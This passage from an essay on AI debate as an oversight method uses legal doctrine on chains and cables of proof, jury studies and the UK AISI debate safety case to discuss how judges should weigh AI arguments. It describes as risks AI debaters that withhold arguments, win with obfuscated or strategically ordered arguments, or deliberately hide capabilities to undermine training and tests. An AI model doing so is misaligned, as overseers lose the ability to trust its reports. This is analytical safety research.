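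More than a century later, Australia's highest court turned the comparison into a rule. Hamer describes the case, *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990), in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction*. A man convicted of conspiring to import heroin argued that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt every fact behind the inference of guilt. Two undercover officers had testified to hearing him take instructions, several accomplices had implicated him, and there was evidence of suspicious payments. The court rejected his argument and held that the prosecution must prove an indispensable link in a chain of reasoning to that standard, but not each strand of a cable.

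A judge in an earlier appeal in the same case had given the arithmetic. Suppose three facts are each 90% likely to be correct. If any one would be enough to show guilt, the chance that at least one is correct is 99.9%. If guilt requires all three, the chance that all are correct is less than 73%, and a fourth necessary fact brings it below 66%.

The 99.9% figure depends on the facts being independent. Suppose three witnesses say they saw the accused at different stages of a robbery. If there is a 5% chance that all three saw the accused's twin, the probability that at least one is right can't exceed 95%, which many jurors would think too low for a conviction.

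Real cases usually combine the two structures. In *The Queen v Maleckas*, the accused admitted killing someone with a kitchen knife but claimed self-defence. The prosecution's answer depended on the victim having been seated. Its evidence for this was an eyewitness, a broken chair with blood on it, a knife on the floor nearby, and an expert's opinion about the angle of the wounds. One appeal judge thought the jury had to be sure that the victim was seated, but not that the expert was right about the angle. Hamer finds this consistent with the later rule in *Shepherd*.

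AI debate could use this distinction by having debaters say, before they argue, which claims their conclusion depends on. Refuting one of those claims would decide the debate, while refuting a piece of supporting evidence would only reduce the total support for the conclusion. The bakery owner could lose the argument about the adviser and still win the debate. Debaters would sometimes disagree about which claims are essential, and an evasive debater would say that none are, but the judge could ask what would follow if a particular claim were false.

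Judges have also warned against looking at strands one at a time. In the High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Hillier* (2007), an appeal court had overturned a murder conviction, relying partly on evidence that suggested someone else might have been in the victim's house. The High Court found that the appeal judges had assessed this evidence separately from the rest. It held that nobody should consider a circumstantial case "piecemeal", because one piece of evidence can resolve a doubt about another. It sent the case back for a new appeal hearing without deciding whether the accused was guilty. A debate that narrows to one piece of evidence is piecemeal by design. That works if the evidence is an indispensable link, but if it is only a strand, the result has to be weighed with the other evidence.

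The case in Hamer's title lends some support to the stricter approach. A jury convicted Lindy Chamberlain of murdering her baby after hearing that there were traces of a baby's blood in the family car. In 1984, the High Court judges who upheld the conviction thought jurors shouldn't rely on any basic fact that they doubted, even as one strand among many. Two of them disregarded the blood because the experts disagreed about the tests. Hamer argues that this approach wrongly discards evidence that could be strong in combination. In this case, however, it was right to exclude the blood evidence. Some of the "blood" turned out to be a sound-deadening compound and other traces were copper dust, and the conviction was eventually overturned.

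Jurors had no good way to judge the blood tests for themselves, and a supervisor will often be in the same position with an AI system's technical claims. Vivid evidence that nobody present can evaluate may deserve a stricter test than one consideration among many would normally get. The stricter test didn't help Chamberlain in 1984, though, because the judges thought the other evidence was sufficient.

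### Adding up elements and telling stories

Chains cause a different difficulty in civil cases, where a claimant generally has to show that each element of a claim is more likely than not. If a claim has two independent elements and each is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is only 49%. The claimant has proved each element and should win, even though the whole claim is more likely false than true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed this problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

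One solution is to require a higher probability for each element. Hamer notes that the threshold would then depend on the length of the chain and the strength of the other links. For the whole chain to reach 50%, two equally strong links would each need about 71%, and five would each need about 87%. A debate judge who approves a ten-step argument because every step seems more likely than not could easily approve a false conclusion.

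Cohen thought the courts were right to judge each element separately, and that the difficulty came from applying mathematical probability to legal proof. He proposed a different kind of probability, which grades a hypothesis by how many relevant circumstances favour it, in order of importance. Dark clouds, a falling barometer, an offshore wind and the time of year might give the hypothesis of rain a grade of four. Cohen does not multiply these grades, so the whole claim has at least the grade of its weakest element. Hamer objects that the grades capture only crudely how a case gets stronger as evidence accumulates.

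Jurors seem to use neither cluster thinking nor sequence thinking. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that people who hear a case build a story of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. In an experiment they published in 1988, mock jurors received the same evidence about a killing, but in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's was arranged witness by witness, 78% chose a guilty verdict. When the researchers swapped the two arrangements, 31% did.

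That is a very large effect for a change that added no facts. It suggests that a debater who never lies or leaves anything out could still win by arranging the evidence well. Building a story can help people consider how the evidence fits together, and may reveal contradictions that they would miss in a list. But every detail added to a story is one more thing that has to be true, so a detailed story can seem more convincing while becoming less probable. A simple precaution would be to make both debaters present their evidence in the same format, such as a timeline.

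### What debate needs from its judges

Whether overseers should insist on chains of reasoning also depends on what else is needed for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the requirements. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, then sends out a report.

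Debate needs four things for this to work:

- **Exploration.** The debaters must not hold back arguments that would win, for instance because they don't want people to learn about them.
- **No obfuscated arguments.** A debater must not be able to win with a false argument whose flaw nobody can find.
- **Stability.** Small changes in the probabilities of sub-answers must not change the main answer.
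- **Good human input.** The people at the end of the debate, or the models that imitate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough.

The exploration requirement limits how far an opponent can correct one-sided evidence. If two copies of the same system are both disposed to withhold something, neither will bring it up. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly.

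UK AISI's post about the sketch distinguishes random human errors from systematic ones. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases, will not. The institute expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. The sketch makes this easier by excluding questions that involve value judgements, but this rules out many of the questions that most need weighing, such as whether a project's importance outweighs its risks.

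According to the post, some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, without a deductive argument to support them. It treats this as a limit on the questions debate can answer, and presents false claims that someone can defend convincingly as the greater concern. That concern is perhaps the best reason to prefer checkable arguments. An overseer loses something useful by rejecting a true claim that nobody can explain, but may act on a false claim after accepting it.

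Rejecting a claim can also be risky. If the system gives a well-founded but unexplained warning that an experiment will go wrong, an overseer who ignores it will run the experiment. Insisting on a chain of reasoning is safest when the claim is a reason to do something risky, but makes less sense when the claim is a warning and little would be lost by heeding it.

### What mixed procedures would cost

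Karnofsky uses chains of reasoning to explore a question and clusters of considerations to decide it. His team puts a lot of work into tracing how a charity's activities lead to results, then limits how much that analysis counts in the final recommendation. In a debate run this way, the two sides would build and attack chains of reasoning, and the judge would then weigh whatever survived alongside everything else known about the question.

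This makes good use of what debaters do best, but it relies heavily on human input. The judge has to take in the whole case, which loses much of the labour saved by examining only one branch. The judge also decides by overall impression, and experts who did this predicted grades and job performance less accurately than formulas did. A debater who won every exchange but lost the final weighing would get little indication of what to do differently.

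Another option is to let the judge discount an argument without refuting it, as a cluster thinker does. This gives some protection against obfuscated arguments and clever persuaders. The estimator in prover-estimator debate can similarly doubt a conclusion without saying which step is false. Karnofsky also thinks that having to persuade cluster thinkers makes people with speculative arguments investigate more and improve their case.

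The drawback is that judges can discount true claims just because they find them strange. If they do this consistently, debaters will learn to give unsurprising answers. As a safeguard, the judge could say what would restore the argument's weight, so that an honest debater knows what to work on. Karnofsky's advice for discussions with cluster thinkers suggests offering better evidence for an uncertain number, even one that both sides already accept as a best guess, or a separate argument that reaches the same conclusion from a substantially different model.

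The judge and debaters could also agree on a list of considerations beforehand, debate each one separately, and add up the scores by a fixed rule, much as the Mediating Assessments Protocol separates ratings in company decisions. Each dispute would stay narrow enough for a person to judge, and a debater could no longer win by adding fifty more favourable considerations or quietly replace one after losing the debate about it.

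Judging 20 considerations, however, could take 20 debates. Checking a random sample would take less effort, but that works well only when the total isn't close to a tie. Somebody also has to write a good list and notice when several items share a cause, and the rules need an exception for something nobody thought to list, such as a collapsed bridge.

Scoring considerations separately doesn't remove the need for good human input either. If judges' likelihood ratios for the 20 considerations are typically off by a factor of 1.1, the total is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 when the errors go in random directions, and by 6.7 when they all go the same way. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. But in a cluster, a blocked claim may have belonged in the total, so the judge would have to treat the total as incomplete.

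The safety case is itself a chain of four claims: the debaters have learned to play well, good play leads to mostly correct answers, the error rate won't rise once the system is in use, and the setting can tolerate a few errors. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole case has about a 66% chance of holding.

Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the argument based on debate with other kinds of argument, such as tests of how the system behaves and studies of its internal workings. They hope that several independent arguments could make a decent case even if each has flaws. If two independent arguments each had a 66% chance of holding, there would be an 88% chance that at least one holds. But a system that deliberately hides what it can do might undermine both the debate training and the behavioural tests, and then the argument from those tests would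 add much less.
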